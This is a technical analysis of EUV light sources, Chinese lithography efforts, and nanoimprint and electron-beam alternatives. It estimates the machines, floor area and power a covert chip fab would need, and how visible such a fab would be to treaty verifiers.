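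The gap widened as the required power rose. XTREME estimated that an eighth of the light reaches the scanner, and good tin discharges turned about 2 per cent of their electricity into EUV. At those rates, a 100-watt source has to release 40 kilowatts between its electrodes, and a 600-watt source 240 kilowatts. A laser-heated plasma sits in the middle of its chamber, with the nearest mirror some 20 centimetres away and the laser on another floor, so its power can be raised without melting the parts that drive it.

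ASML tried both laser-driven and discharge sources. One of its pre-production scanners, at the Belgian research institute imec, ran on a discharge source from XTREME. In 2013, ASML bought Cymer, an American maker of laser-driven sources, and XTREME's Japanese owner, Ushio, closed XTREME. Discharge sources are still used in machines that inspect masks, where a few watts are enough.

### Conversion efficiency and electricity

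Developers compare sources by their conversion efficiency:

conversion efficiency = EUV energy emitted into a hemisphere ÷ laser energy that hits the tin

Only light within 1 per cent of 13.5 nanometres counts as useful output, because the scanner's mirrors reflect little else. Efficiency is calculated from the laser energy for a laser-driven source, and from the electrical energy released between the electrodes for a discharge source. This makes discharge sources look worse than they are, because the calculation leaves out the electricity a laser wastes, which is most of what it uses, before any light reaches the tin.

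*Experimental Study on EUV Radiation Characteristics of 1 μm Laser‐Excited Solid Sn* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that carbon dioxide lasers turn less than 5 per cent of their electricity into light, while solid-state lasers, which produce light in a crystal, turn about 20 per cent. *激光等离子体13.5 nm极紫外光刻光源进展* (Zong, Hu and colleagues, 2020) lists the laser powers that the Japanese company Gigaphoton planned for its sources, including 27 kilowatts for 250 watts of EUV. At a conversion efficiency of 5.5 per cent, a 27-kilowatt laser would produce about 1,500 watts of EUV at the plasma, about a sixth of which would reach the scanner.

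| Driver of a 250-watt source | Electricity turned into laser light or discharge | Conversion efficiency | Share of EUV reaching the scanner | Electricity, kilowatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide laser | under 5% | 5.5% | 1/6 | over 540 |
| Solid-state laser | 20% | 3.42% | 1/6 | 220 |
| Discharge, good tin design | nearly all | 2% | 1/8 | 100 |
| Discharge, as simulated by Wang and colleagues | nearly all | 0.23% | 1/8 | 870 |

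Pumps and cooling use additional power, so KEK estimated that a complete 250-watt plasma source would draw 1.1 megawatts. Only the carbon dioxide laser has a track record in sources this powerful. The solid-state source in the table would need a laser of more than 40 kilowatts, but Hu and colleagues describe one-kilowatt lasers as mature and ten-kilowatt lasers as a hope for the future.

These figures explain much of the Chinese interest in other designs. The German company Trumpf is the only supplier of ASML's drive laser, which weighs over 17 tonnes, and China cannot buy it. China has its own large solid-state laser industry, and a columnist quoted by Asia Times says solid-state lasers avoid the patents on carbon dioxide systems. A discharge source needs no powerful laser. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* accepts that LDP is simpler, smaller and cheaper for inspection, but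 doubts that it stays cheap in lithography.

### What Chinese groups have measured

#### Lin Nan's solid-state laser

The best-documented result comes from Hu and colleagues, led by Lin Nan, who worked at ASML from 2015 to 2021. They fired a 1,064-nanometre laser, with pulses of up to 600 millijoules, at tin in a vacuum chamber, varied the intensity, and measured the light with calibrated instruments. Conversion efficiency peaked at 3.42 per cent and fell at higher intensities.

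The target was solid tin, not droplets as Asia Times reports, and the team moved it after each shot to expose a fresh surface. One pulse gave at most 20 millijoules of EUV. Getting even 100 watts at the plasma would take about 5,000 such pulses a second, each on fresh tin. The team measured how well a plasma emits EUV and did not attempt that rate or test a working source.

The 3.42 per cent is not a record either. Hu and colleagues list 4.9 per cent on solid tin at the University of Central Florida in 2007, and 3.2 per cent on droplets at a Dutch research centre in 2019. Their own measurements suggest that they were limited by low spectral purity, the share of the tin's light between 7 and 20 nanometres that is at the right wavelength. Their purity was only 7 per cent, and the efficiency figure counts only the half of that light emitted into one hemisphere, so they could have reached at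 most 3.5 per cent. A solid-state laser heats denser plasma than a carbon dioxide laser does, and dense plasma absorbs some of its own EUV. The Dutch centre has reached a purity of about 13 per cent, which would put the limit near 6 per cent.

#### Harbin's discharge source

Zhao Yongpeng's group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has long worked on discharge plasma light sources. *13.5 nm放电Xe等离子体极紫外光源* describes an earlier source that used xenon gas. The group's newer project won first prize in a provincial innovation contest at the end of 2024, and the institute praised the project for its efficiency, low cost and compact size.

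Press reports put its output at about 100 watts. Asia Times attributes the figure to "Chinese media", and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* repeats it without a source. Neither says whether the figure refers to power at the plasma or at the scanner's entrance. If it refers to power at the plasma, a scanner would receive about 12 watts. A hundred watts at the entrance would be twice what XTREME and Philips estimated for their sources, which is possible after twenty years, but these reports are not enough evidence for it.

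#### Langdao's 15 watts

Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up founded in 2024, exhibited an LPP source at an industry fair in October 2026. Staff at the stand told the Shanghai news outlet 上观新闻 that 90 per cent of it was of Chinese origin, that it could already expose test patterns, and that mass production was three to five years away (*上观：中国极紫外光源样机国产化率达90%，目前距离量产还需3—5年*). According to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026), the company's website lists a source with a 1,000-watt laser, over 15 watts of EUV and more than 100 hours of continuous operation. The website does not specify where the EUV power was measured, and EconoTimes could not confirm that this was the model on display.

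The 15 watts are probably measured at the plasma. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) gives the conversion efficiency as over 2 per cent, and 2 per cent of 1,000 watts is 20. The collector reflects at most 70 per cent, so it would pass on no more than 14 watts even if it caught all the light. A sixth to an eighth of 20 watts would give an output of about 3 watts. Hu and colleagues likewise expect an output of a few watts from a one-kilowatt laser. They also mention a source in Zurich with a 1,300-watt laser, an efficiency of 1.8 per cent and 23 watts of EUV. The 23 watts is the product of the other two numbers, so it also appears to be the power at the plasma. Langdao's source is probably in the same class as that laboratory machine from 2021.

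It is still a step forward for an industry that needs its own parts. TMTPost reports that Langdao could get mirrors, vacuum systems and pumps from Chinese suppliers, and HardverFokusz.hu reports that a stronger model is in development. Experts cited in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) think such displays are meant to attract funding and persuade the United States that export controls are futile. Both motives would encourage a company to measure where the result looks better.

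### The Dongguan rumour

In March 2025, two users of the social network X posted the same photograph, which supposedly showed an instrument for aligning the optics of a Huawei EUV machine. One of them wrote that Huawei was testing an LDP machine in Dongguan, a city next to Shenzhen, and would begin trial production in the third quarter of 2025 and mass production in 2026. All About Industries traced the story to these posts and treated it as a rumour.

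The production dates were almost certainly wrong. Tom's Hardware notes that no primary source ever confirmed them. In December 2025, people with knowledge of China's main EUV project told Reuters that its prototype had not yet produced a working chip. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that in October 2026, when mass production should have been under way, Huawei's Richard Yu said only that Chinese EUV tools were in development and gave no timetable.

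Other parts of the rumour were better supported. Chinese media claimed that same month that Huawei was coordinating more than 3,000 researchers and that an optics institute in Changchun was supplying the optical system. Reuters later reported much the same from its own sources, though it placed the machine in Shenzhen. A verifier who dismissed the rumour because of its absurd schedule would have missed a fairly good lead nine months before the Reuters report.

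### How many scanners a weak source needs

The throughput formula needs the light per wafer and the handling time, which ASML's public figures leave uncertain. EconoTimes supplies another data point: ASML gives 125 wafers an hour for its 250-watt source in 2018. Together with 220 an hour at 600 watts, this implies that each wafer needs about 5,300 joules of source light and 7.5 seconds of handling. The two scanners are of different generations, so the result is rough, but it falls between the two earlier estimates. At 15 watts,

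5,300 / 15 + 7.5 = 361 seconds per wafer, or 10 wafers an hour.

At 100 watts, a wafer takes about a minute. The table gives this middle estimate, with the range from the earlier pair of assumptions in brackets. Each fab uses EUV for 20 layers, and its scanners run 80 per cent of the time.

| Power at the scanner's entrance | Wafers an hour | Scanners, small reference fab | Scanners, large reference fab |
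|---|---|---|---|
| 3 watts | 2 (1–5) | 18 (7–27) | about 350 (140–530) |
| 15 watts | 10 (7–24) | 4 (2–6) | 71 (30–107) |
| 100 watts | 59 (43–106) | 1 | 12 (7–17) |
| 600 watts (ASML) | 220 | 1 | 4 |

One scanner would therefore be enough for the small fab if its source actually delivered 100 watts. A domestically built scanner may well break down more often than ASML's, but two would be enough even if each ran only 40 per cent of the time. With 15-watt sources, one or two scanners would be enough only under the most favourable assumptions.

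The small fab would need less light if it used EUV only for the layers where it helps most. TSMC's first process with EUV used it for about four layers. With five EUV layers instead of 20, the small fab needs seven exposures an hour, which a single 15-watt scanner could probably provide. DUV scanners, of which Chinese firms already own hundreds, would print the other layers, some by multi-patterning. Tom's Hardware reports that a state-owned company in Shanghai planned to build about five more DUV scanners in 2026.

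No such shortcut rescues the large fab. Even with five EUV layers it would need about 18 scanners at 15 watts.

### What weak sources do to a fab's visibility

The Shenzhen prototype suggests how much room a crude EUV machine takes. It fills most of a factory floor, while ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. The estimates here assume that each home-made scanner needs 1,000 square metres, and that its pumps, stages and cooling use 0.4 megawatts whatever its source power, but both numbers are guesses. With a carbon dioxide laser, a machine with a 100-watt source would then draw 0.8 megawatts, and one with a 15-watt source a little under 0.5.

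For the small fab, one 100-watt scanner would add 1,000 square metres to a cleanroom of 3,000 to 4,500 square metres, and less than 1 megawatt to a power load of 10 to 30 megawatts, so nobody could tell the difference from outside. Four 15-watt scanners would roughly double the floor area, but the fab would still fit in an ordinary factory building, and the extra 2 megawatts would be hard to detect.

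The large fab would change much more. Twelve 100-watt scanners would occupy 12,000 square metres and draw 10 megawatts, which is noticeable but tolerable. Seventy-one 15-watt scanners would occupy 71,000 square metres, two to three times the area of the rest of the cleanroom, and draw about 33 megawatts. They would use nearly 50 kilowatt-hours per wafer pass, compared with 5.5 for ASML's current scanner.

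An accelerator needs nearly the same space and power however little of its light a fab uses, whereas a plasma source can be scaled down to match the fab's needs. A plasma source would therefore be much less conspicuous for a state that wants only a small hidden fab, and it is also further along in development.

The large fab's distinctive purchases are mirrors. Every scanner needs its own collector and projection optics, which take months to make, so the large fab would need at least a dozen sets, compared with one or two for the small fab. Reuters' sources say optics are also the Chinese programme's weakest area. A verifier with an informant at one of the few institutes that can polish such mirrors could count the scanners without knowing where they are.

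Developing EUV light sources has a good innocent explanation, because they can be used to inspect masks and wafers, which takes far less power than lithography. *ASML的第二道防线被撕开缺口！国产量检测要用EUV了* (2026), a Chinese technology report from 快科技, names five companies developing sources for inspection, including Langdao and a firm that Lin Nan founded to work on tin droplets. Purchases of tin-droplet generators or a few small EUV mirrors could therefore come from any company in this industry, and only the laser's power or the size of the optics would suggest a lithography scanner.

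### The Shenzhen prototype

On 17 December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* revealed that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built an EUV machine. Former ASML engineers had completed it in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's scanners. It produced EUV light but no working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

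The account is probably right in outline, but it deserves some caution because it rests on anonymous sources. Two people described the machine, and others confirmed parts of the story, such as the use of false names. Asia Times points out that a commentary in the state newspaper *Global Times* criticized the report's tone and its unnamed sources but did not deny that the laboratory exists. Yu's remarks in 2026 are also consistent with the report.

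Parts of the effort had been visible for years, and anyone who followed the field knew that China was trying to build an EUV machine. China began recruiting chip experts from abroad in 2019, offering signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000, terms that Reuters found in government policy documents. Huawei recruiters had approached ASML employees since at least 2020. Lin's team filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months. The institute in Changchun advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers in March 2025, and Dutch intelligence warned the following month that China was recruiting staff from high-tech companies.

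The public did not learn that China had built a working prototype until nine to eleven months after its completion, about six years after the programme began. In April 2025, when the prototype was already producing light, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He may still be right about a machine fit for production. Foreign intelligence services may have known more than he did, but if so, they did not disclose it.

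Reuters learned of the machine from people, and nothing in its account suggests that satellite images, electricity bills or supplier records revealed it, even though the machine contained parts from old ASML scanners and export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Canon told Reuters it was unaware of any such use. The sources said that intermediary companies sometimes concealed the final buyer. Supplier records work well for tracking new scanners, but they worked badly here because the parts were second-hand.

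Reuters gave neither an address nor the power of the light source, and as of late 2026 no public report has convincingly supplied either. Trade fairs and journals also lagged well behind the secret work. The Shanghai report on Langdao's source called it the most advanced Chinese EUV source on public display, more than a year and a half after engineers in Shenzhen had a complete machine running.

### One machine compared with a working fab

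There was much less to hide with the prototype than there would be with even the small reference fab. The prototype is one machine in one building, in a city full of electronics factories. It can stand idle for weeks and needs no steady supply of wafers, gases and ultrapure water. A fab needs that supply, about 150 other machines, shift workers to run them, and a way to get finished chips to a data centre. It also has to stay hidden longer, through years of construction and then years of production.

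Staff are the most obvious difference, because people revealed the prototype. How often a fab's staff would leak is uncertain, as a crude calculation shows. Suppose the programme had one serious leak in six years. If 3,000 people knew enough to reveal it, that is one leak per 18,000 person-years, and a fab with 300 informed employees could expect one leak every 60 years. However, Reuters' sources described isolated teams whose members did not know what the others were doing. If only 100 people understood the whole programme, the rate is one leak per 600 person-years, and the same fab could expect one every two years. A single case is too little evidence to choose between these rates, but the second seems closer to the truth for a fab, since its process engineers would almost inevitably learn what kind of chips they make.

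A leak of this kind may still not give a verifier enough evidence for an inspection. In Guanlan, satellite images showed journalists the exact site but did not settle who owned the plants or what they made. In Shenzhen, informants identified the owner and the purpose, but the published report gave the location only as a city of more than 17 million people. To demand access to a hidden fab, a state would need to know the exact location, owner and purpose of the same building.

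## Nanoimprint and electron-beam writing as ways to do without EUV light

Optics are the weakest area of China's EUV programme, according to Reuters' sources, and a better light source would not change that. Nanoimprint stamps the pattern into the resist and electron-beam writing draws it, so neither needs EUV mirrors. Both can already make lines fine enough for a 7-nanometre chip. But imprinting leaves too many defects for large processors, and covering one layer of one wafer with a single electron beam takes between ten hours and six weeks.

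### How an imprint machine prints a layer

The stamp, called a template, is a plate of clear quartz with the pattern cut into its surface. The Japanese company Canon makes the most advanced imprint machine, which Koch and Patel (2025) describe in *Nanoimprint Lithography*. An inkjet head prints droplets of liquid resist onto one field of the wafer, an area of 26 by 33 millimetres, with more droplets where the pattern needs more material. The machine then lowers the template. Gas pressure from behind makes the template bulge by about 10 micrometres, so its centre touches first and pushes excess resist outwards. The resist flows into the hollows by capillary action, so a pressure of less than a twentieth of an atmosphere is enough.

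While the resist is still liquid, microscopes read alignment marks on the wafer through the clear template. Small actuators shift and squeeze the template until its pattern lines up with the layer below, and a laser corrects finer mismatches by warming selected spots. A flash of ultraviolet light then hardens the resist, the template lifts off, and the machine moves to the next field.

Each imprint takes about 1.3 seconds. A wafer has roughly 100 fields, counting the incomplete ones at its edge, and loading and measuring add another 10 per cent:

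100 × 1.3 × 1.1 = 143 seconds per wafer, or 25 wafers an hour.

Canon groups four such stations into a cluster that should process 100 wafers an hour. In an older Canon paper, *High volume semiconductor manufacturing using nanoimprint lithography*, a four-station cluster reached 90.

The machine's specification, Canon's *FPA-1200NZ2C*, lists a minimum line width of 14 nanometres, which Canon equates with the 5-nanometre generation. It also lists an overlay error (the misalignment between layers) of 4 nanometres or less. The body of a two-station machine measures 2.7 by 6.6 metres.

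Canon says its imprint machine uses up to 90 per cent less power than an EUV scanner, which would put its consumption at 100 to 140 kilowatts. *Nano-Imprint Lithography (NIL)*, from the Japanese template maker Dai Nippon Printing (DNP), gives a similar saving, but that figure comes from joint work with Canon and so isn't independent. The claim is still plausible, because an imprint machine has no plasma to heat. Koch and Patel put the price of a four-station cluster at about a tenth of an EUV scanner's.

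### Every template begins with an electron beam

An imprint machine can only copy an existing pattern, so a mask writer first makes a master template, drawing it with thousands of electron beams at once. Writing the master takes at least eight hours for a modern pattern. A special imprint machine then stamps copies of the master, called submasters, and uses those to stamp the working templates that touch the wafers.

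The master template is harder to draw than an ordinary photomask because it carries the pattern at its final size, with features nearer 20 nanometres wide for the critical layers of an advanced chip. A scanner's optics shrink a photomask's pattern fourfold, so the finest features on the most advanced photomasks are about 40 nanometres wide. However, the template's smaller pattern gives the writing tool only a sixteenth of the area to cover.

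Drawing finer lines may require extra steps. DNP (2025) announced a template with 10-nanometre lines, which it made by drawing a coarser pattern and then doubling its density with deposition and etching. The company wants to start mass production in 2027 and is targeting imprint template sales of 4 billion yen (less than $30 million) in the 2030 financial year, so it does not seem to expect fabs to abandon EUV soon.

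The number of templates a fab needs depends on how long each one lasts, and estimates differ widely. Canon's customers report that a template lasts about 50 wafers, according to Koch and Patel. *Metrology Requirements for Nanoimprint Lithography* (Resnick 2026), a presentation from Canon's American subsidiary, gives 80 lots, or 2,000 wafers at the usual 25 per lot. A photomask lasts for well over 100,000 wafers.

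If a fab imprinted the 20 layers that would otherwise use EUV, it would need the following:

| | Small reference fab | Large reference fab |
|---|---|---|
| Imprinted wafer passes a month | 20,000 | 400,000 |
| Working templates a month, if each lasts 50 wafers | 400 | 8,000 |
| Working templates a month, if each lasts 2,000 wafers | 10 | 200 |

Canon's replication machine is designed to make four templates an hour. If templates have the shorter lifetime, the small fab would use one machine for about 100 hours a month, while the large fab would need three machines running about 90 per cent of the time. Resnick lists only three replication machines, one of them an older model.

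Inspecting the templates is a bigger obstacle. Resnick reports that electron-beam inspection can detect small enough defects but is too slow, while optical inspection is fast enough but lacks the resolution. Koch and Patel estimate that inspecting a template takes about as long as the template lasts in use, which is two hours at 25 wafers an hour. At that rate, the small fab could check every template with two inspection machines, and the large one would need 27. Koch and Patel estimate that equipping a single modern fab this way would take most of a year's world production of such machines.

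### Why imprinting suits memory better than processors

Because the template touches the wafer, a hard particle caught between them can ruin more than one chip. Canon's *Nanoimprint Lithography* acknowledges that particles can destroy the template's pattern. The machine then stamps the same flaw into every field until someone replaces the template. If each field holds 100 small chips, the flaw spoils one chip in 100. The largest AI processors fill the whole field, so the same flaw could spoil every one stamped with the damaged template.

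Other defects occur at random, for instance where resist fails to fill a hollow or a thin line collapses. If every defect is fatal, the share of good chips is

yield = e^(−D × A × n)

Here D is the number of defects per square centimetre in each imprinted layer, A is the chip's area in square centimetres, and n is the number of imprinted layers. Resnick shows five months of tests on lines somewhat over 20 nanometres wide, in which D never exceeded 0.03. If D were 0.03, 55 per cent of chips with an area of 1 square centimetre would survive 20 imprinted layers, but only 0.6 per cent of processors that fill the 8.6-square-centimetre field would. Canon would have to reduce D to 0.004 to bring the yield of those processors to 50 per cent.

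The formula overstates the effect of defects on AI processors, because designers include spare cores and can switch off faulty ones. Memory chips tolerate defects even better, because they consist almost entirely of identical cells and the manufacturer can replace a faulty row with a spare. Resnick says the machine's defect levels are now stable enough for mass production of 3D NAND, the flash memory in phones and solid-state drives, but does not make the same claim for processors.

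NAND also has looser alignment requirements than other advanced chips. *Nanoimprint performance improvements for high volume semiconductor device manufacturing* (Shudo, Torii and colleagues, 2024) gives the allowable overlay error for critical layers of DRAM, a computer's working memory, as 15 to 20 per cent of the half-pitch, or 2.1 to 2.8 nanometres at a half-pitch of 14 nanometres. The same rule would allow 3 to 4 nanometres for the densest wiring of a 7-nanometre processor, which has a half-pitch near 20 nanometres.

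Koch and Patel call Canon's overlay error about four times too large, which is fair for the most advanced chips, but it looks much closer to adequate for a 7-nanometre processor. Resnick reports average errors of 2.2 to 2.4 nanometres when a Canon machine printed on top of a layer from a DUV immersion scanner. Those wafers were demonstrations, and Canon may find it difficult to repeat the result over months of production. Its machine reads marks only at the corners of each field, while ASML's scanners read about ten times as many across the whole wafer.

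The memory companies Kioxia and Micron have both tested the machine. They would gain a great deal from a cheaper alternative to EUV, yet in conference talks every year they complain about defects and about the cost and lifetime of templates. According to Huxiu's *深圳光芯片公司接收国产纳米压印设备 单片成本仅为DUV十分之一* (2026), which cites a Chinese consultancy, Samsung was already using nanoimprint to mass-produce flash memory in 2020. That is hard to reconcile with *China's Prinano delivers first domestic nanoimprint litho tool* (van Gerven, 2025), which dates Canon's first sale of an imprint machine to 2024. At least one of Canon's early machines went to a research centre, the Texas Institute for Electronics (Canon USA, 2024).

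### Prinano and the other Chinese makers

Prinano, in Hangzhou, is China's leading nanoimprint company. Its founder studied under Stephen Chou, who invented the technique in the 1990s. In August 2025 Prinano delivered its first machine of the type Canon makes, which prints resist with an inkjet and stamps one field at a time. TrendForce's *China's Prinano Delivers First Homegrown Nanoimprint Lithography Machine, Challenging Canon* (2025) gives line widths below 10 nanometres, finer than Canon's 14.

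Fine lines are weak evidence that the machine could make processors, since the resolution comes mostly from the template. Overlay and throughput matter more, and van Gerven found both unclear. EEFocus reports that the resist left under the pattern is less than 10 nanometres thick and varies by less than 2 nanometres, which helps later etching. It also reports initial trials on memory, microdisplays, optical chips and packaging. The customer makes specialised chips rather than advanced processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-based firm delivers its first chipmaking tool that stamps nanoscale processor designs*.

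In June 2026 Prinano delivered a different kind of machine to Lice Technology, a Shenzhen company that makes optical chips. The machine uses air pressure to stamp an entire 200-millimetre wafer at once. Prinano says optical chips made this way cost a tenth as much as those made with DUV. iFeng's *完全绕开ASML深紫外光刻路线* (2026) notes that Prinano has not published yield or shipment figures and that nobody outside the company has verified its results.

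Stamping a whole wafer at once is fast, but the machine cannot correct the alignment field by field, which an AI processor with dozens of precisely aligned layers would require. Huxiu says that imprinting currently suits products with fewer than ten layers to align, and that makers still cannot predict when a template will wear out. TrendForce reported in 2026 that Prinano does not intend to compete in AI chips. A government could still try to use the machines for AI chips, but Prinano's plans suggest where its engineers think the machines work.

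### Why writing with electrons is slow

An electron-beam writer needs no template or mask. Magnetic lenses focus the electrons to a spot a few nanometres wide, and a computer steers the spot across the resist and switches it on and off. Research laboratories like these machines because changing the design only means changing a file. The drawback is that the machine has to deliver every electron through one narrow beam:

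writing time = (dose × written area) / beam current

A typical dose for electron-beam writing is 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of 707 square centimetres, and if the pattern covers half of it, the resist needs about 35 millicoulombs. A beam of 1 microampere delivers that in 35,000 seconds, or about 10 hours. At 10 nanoamperes, a more typical current for fine research work, the same exposure takes 41 days.

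Even a small fab would need an impractical number of these machines. At 10 hours per exposure and 20,000 exposures a month, the small reference fab would need about 270 writers running continuously, or 340 running 80 per cent of the time. The large fab would need 6,700. With beams of 10 nanoamperes, the small fab would need 34,000, almost certainly more than the world's toolmakers have ever built.

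Raising the current does not help much, because electrons repel one another and a stronger beam spreads out and blurs the pattern. The electronics also limit speed. Half a wafer holds about 350 trillion dots 10 nanometres across, and a machine that writes 100 million dots a second would need about 41 days to write them, whatever its current. To finish in 10 hours, a single beam would have to write 10 billion dots a second or stamp larger shapes in one go. The 1-microampere writer is therefore a generous assumption for lines this fine.

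A more sensitive resist would shorten the writing time because it needs fewer electrons, but it would also make the lines rougher. At 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, only about six electrons land on each square nanometre, and with fewer, random differences between neighbouring spots increase.

### Many beams at once

Thousands of weak beams can together deliver a large current without blurring. The Dutch company Mapper built a machine on this principle and installed it at CEA-Leti, a research institute in Grenoble. *Performance validation of Mapper's FLX-1200* (2019) describes 65,000 parallel beams and a speed of one wafer an hour. Delivering 35 millicoulombs in an hour would take a total current of about 10 microamperes, or only 0.15 nanoamperes per beam.

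Mapper aimed this machine at chips of the 28-nanometre generation, whose features are much coarser than those of AI processors. Its overlay was also poor, with an error of 25 nanometres in tests at Grenoble, which is more than the width of a line on a 7-nanometre chip.

Steggemann (2018), in a presentation of Mapper's plans, expected each machine to process over 450 wafers a month. At that rate, the small reference fab would need 44 machines for its 20 layers, and the large fab would need 890. A planned successor with more than a million beams would have processed over 5,000 wafers a month, reducing the number of machines to four for the small fab and 80 for the large one. Mapper went bankrupt at the end of 2018, before it could build the successor. A month later, ASML agreed to buy Mapper's intellectual property and offered jobs to its engineers (ASML, 2019).

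Other companies still build multi-beam writers, but for easier work. The American company Multibeam delivered one to Taiwan in July 2026, according to iXBT.com's *Тайвань получил литограф, который «рисует» микросхемы электронными лучами* (2026). The machine's intended products include optical components, quantum devices and packages that combine several chips, as SecurityLab's *Тайвань прощается с фотошаблонами* (2026) reports.

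A fab could also use electron beams only for its sparsest layers. Suppose it writes five layers of small holes or cuts, each covering 5 per cent of the wafer instead of 50. Each exposure then takes one hour at 1 microampere, and the small fab needs nine writers instead of 340. The large fab still needs about 170. The lower coverage shortens exposures only if the machine skips the empty areas, because a machine whose beams sweep the whole wafer takes as long for a sparse layer as for a dense one.

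### The "Xizhi" writer

In August 2025 Zhejiang University announced Xizhi, China's first domestically made commercial electron-beam writer. According to EHangzhou's *China unveils first homegrown electron beam lithography machine* (2025), a page from the Hangzhou city government, it accelerates electrons with 100 kilovolts, writes lines 8 nanometres wide with an accuracy of 0.6 nanometres, and looks like a large steel cabinet. The university intends it for quantum chips and early versions of new designs.

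Xizhi's developers said export controls had kept leading Chinese institutes from buying similar machines. The controls have not kept all such machines out of China, since Tongji University's *Electron beam lithography* lists a German 100-kilovolt writer with a minimum line width of less than 7.8 nanometres. Xizhi therefore seems to match a type of machine that some Chinese researchers already use, but it would still matter if foreign suppliers stopped servicing those machines.

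Wccftech's *China Reportedly Develops Lithography Machine* notes that Xizhi writes point by point, which can take hours. Hours would be a very optimistic estimate for a full wafer, since one layer would take weeks if Xizhi's beam current is similar to that of other research writers.

Xizhi could be more useful for making templates. The pattern on a template covers only 8.6 square centimetres, so a beam of 10 nanoamperes could draw it in 12 hours at a dose of 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, with half the area exposed. The resists that give the smoothest lines need higher doses. At five times the dose, one master template would take two and a half days, and a set of 20 would take 50 days. A fab that keeps making the same chip needs only one set, plus replacements.

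One research electron-beam writer could thus produce masters fast enough for a small imprint fab, but it is less certain that they would be accurate enough. Tongji's machine writes squares 1 millimetre across, so it would have to join 858 of them to fill one template. Resnick reports that a multi-beam mask writer places features to within about 1 nanometre over the whole pattern. EHangzhou does not give the distance over which Xizhi's 0.6-nanometre figure applies.

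### How the fab would look from outside

The table compares the equipment for the 20 layers that would otherwise use EUV. It assumes 45 square metres for each pair of imprint stations, including the space around them, and 25 square metres for each electron-beam machine. It also assumes 15 kilowatts for a single-beam writer and 50 for one of Mapper's machines. Apart from Canon's dimensions, these are guesses. The table assumes that all machines run 80 per cent of the time except Mapper's, for which it uses the company's monthly figure.

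| Lithography | Small reference fab | Large reference fab |
|---|---|---|
| Current EUV scanners, for comparison | 1 scanner; 1.2 MW | 4 scanners; 5 MW |
| Nanoimprint, at Canon's speed | 2 stations; 45 m²; 0.1 MW | 28 stations; 630 m²; 0.7–1 MW |
| Single electron beams, 1 microampere | 340 writers; 8,500 m²; 5 MW | 6,700 writers; 168,000 m²; 100 MW |
| Mapper's machine | 44 machines; 1,100 m²; 2 MW | 890 machines; 22,000 m²; 45 MW |
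| Single electron beams, five sparse layers only | 9 writers; 225 m²; 0.1 MW | 170 writers; 4,200 m²; 2.5 MW |

Nanoimprint is the only one of these methods that would make a whole fab less conspicuous, and only slightly. It would cut the small fab's power use by about 1 megawatt out of 10 to 30, and the large fab's by about 4 out of 100 to 200. Koch and Patel describe imprinting as a drop-in replacement for EUV because the later steps are the same. The fab would still need the same etching, deposition and cleaning machines, and the utilities that serve them. From above, it would look almost exactly like a fab with one EUV scanner.

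Single-beam writing would have the opposite effect if a fab used it for all 20 layers. The small fab's cleanroom would roughly triple in size, and the large fab would need an extra 168,000 square metres, several times the area of everything else in its cleanroom. The beams themselves would be undetectable, because each carries a tenth of a watt (100 kilovolts at 1 microampere) and the machine's steel casing absorbs the few X-rays it produces.

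The bigger change would be in the fab's purchases, which would not include tin-droplet generators, drive lasers weighing many tonnes or large EUV mirrors, all of which have few suppliers and few other uses. ASML would have nothing to service unless the fab also used ASML's DUV scanners. A fab that wrote some layers directly with electron beams could do without masks for them, so mask shops would have no record of those layers' designs.

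An imprint fab would instead use up quartz, because its templates are made from the same blank plates as DUV photomasks. A fab that makes one chip design normally needs a set of perhaps 80 to 100 masks, which last for years. If templates really wear out after 50 wafers, the small fab would need 400 blanks a month, and the large one nearly 100,000 a year. A supplier would probably notice the larger order. If Canon's figure of 2,000 wafers is right, the small fab would need only about ten a month, which would attract no attention.

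An order for an imprint machine is weak evidence of a chip fab because many buyers use these machines for other things. The Chinese company Tianren makes about 30 a year, mainly for augmented-reality glasses and biochips, according to Huxiu. Canon's machines are rarer and easier to track, but Koch and Patel warn that Japanese export controls do not stop a buyer from reselling one abroad. A verifier counting them would therefore have to check where each machine is now as well as where Canon delivered it. Many universities own an electron-beam writer, so a single order would not be evidence of a fab, but an order for hundreds would have no ordinary explanation.

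### Could either make AI processors today?

Neither method can make large AI processors at a useful yield today. If defects fell no lower than the worst level in Resnick's tests, a small fab that imprinted 20 layers would get about 4,000 of its 720,000 field-sized dies a year through lithography intact. Faults in etching and deposition would then destroy many of those. A few thousand processors would still far exceed the 16-H100 limit on undeclared clusters in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, but it is hard to see why a state would build a fab to get so few.

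Smaller dies would have a far better yield, and the fab could package several together as one processor. This is probably the most promising use of imprinting for AI chips, but it would require better overlay control than any Chinese imprint machine has publicly demonstrated, and more packaging work per processor. According to Bits&Chips, the resists and etching steps used with nanoimprint are also less mature than those for optical lithography.

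A fab that combines either method with DUV is more plausible than one that uses either method alone. A DUV scanner prints a grid of parallel lines, and deposition and etching steps multiply them into finer ones. The fab must then cut these lines in the right places to form a circuit. The cuts cover little area, but they sit so close together that a DUV scanner may need several exposures for each cut layer. An electron-beam writer or an imprint template could make all the cuts in a layer in one pass. Mapper designed its machine to work alongside DUV immersion scanners, Resnick shows a cut layer printed by imprint, and DNP says its new template can replace "a portion" of the EUV steps.

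The benefit depends on how short of scanners the fab is. If five cut layers each take three DUV exposures, the combination saves 15 of the 92 to 116 exposures that a wafer needs. The large fab, which otherwise needs nine to twelve scanners, could then manage with one or two fewer. The small fab uses its single DUV scanner only about half the time, so its only gain would be a few saved etching and deposition steps.

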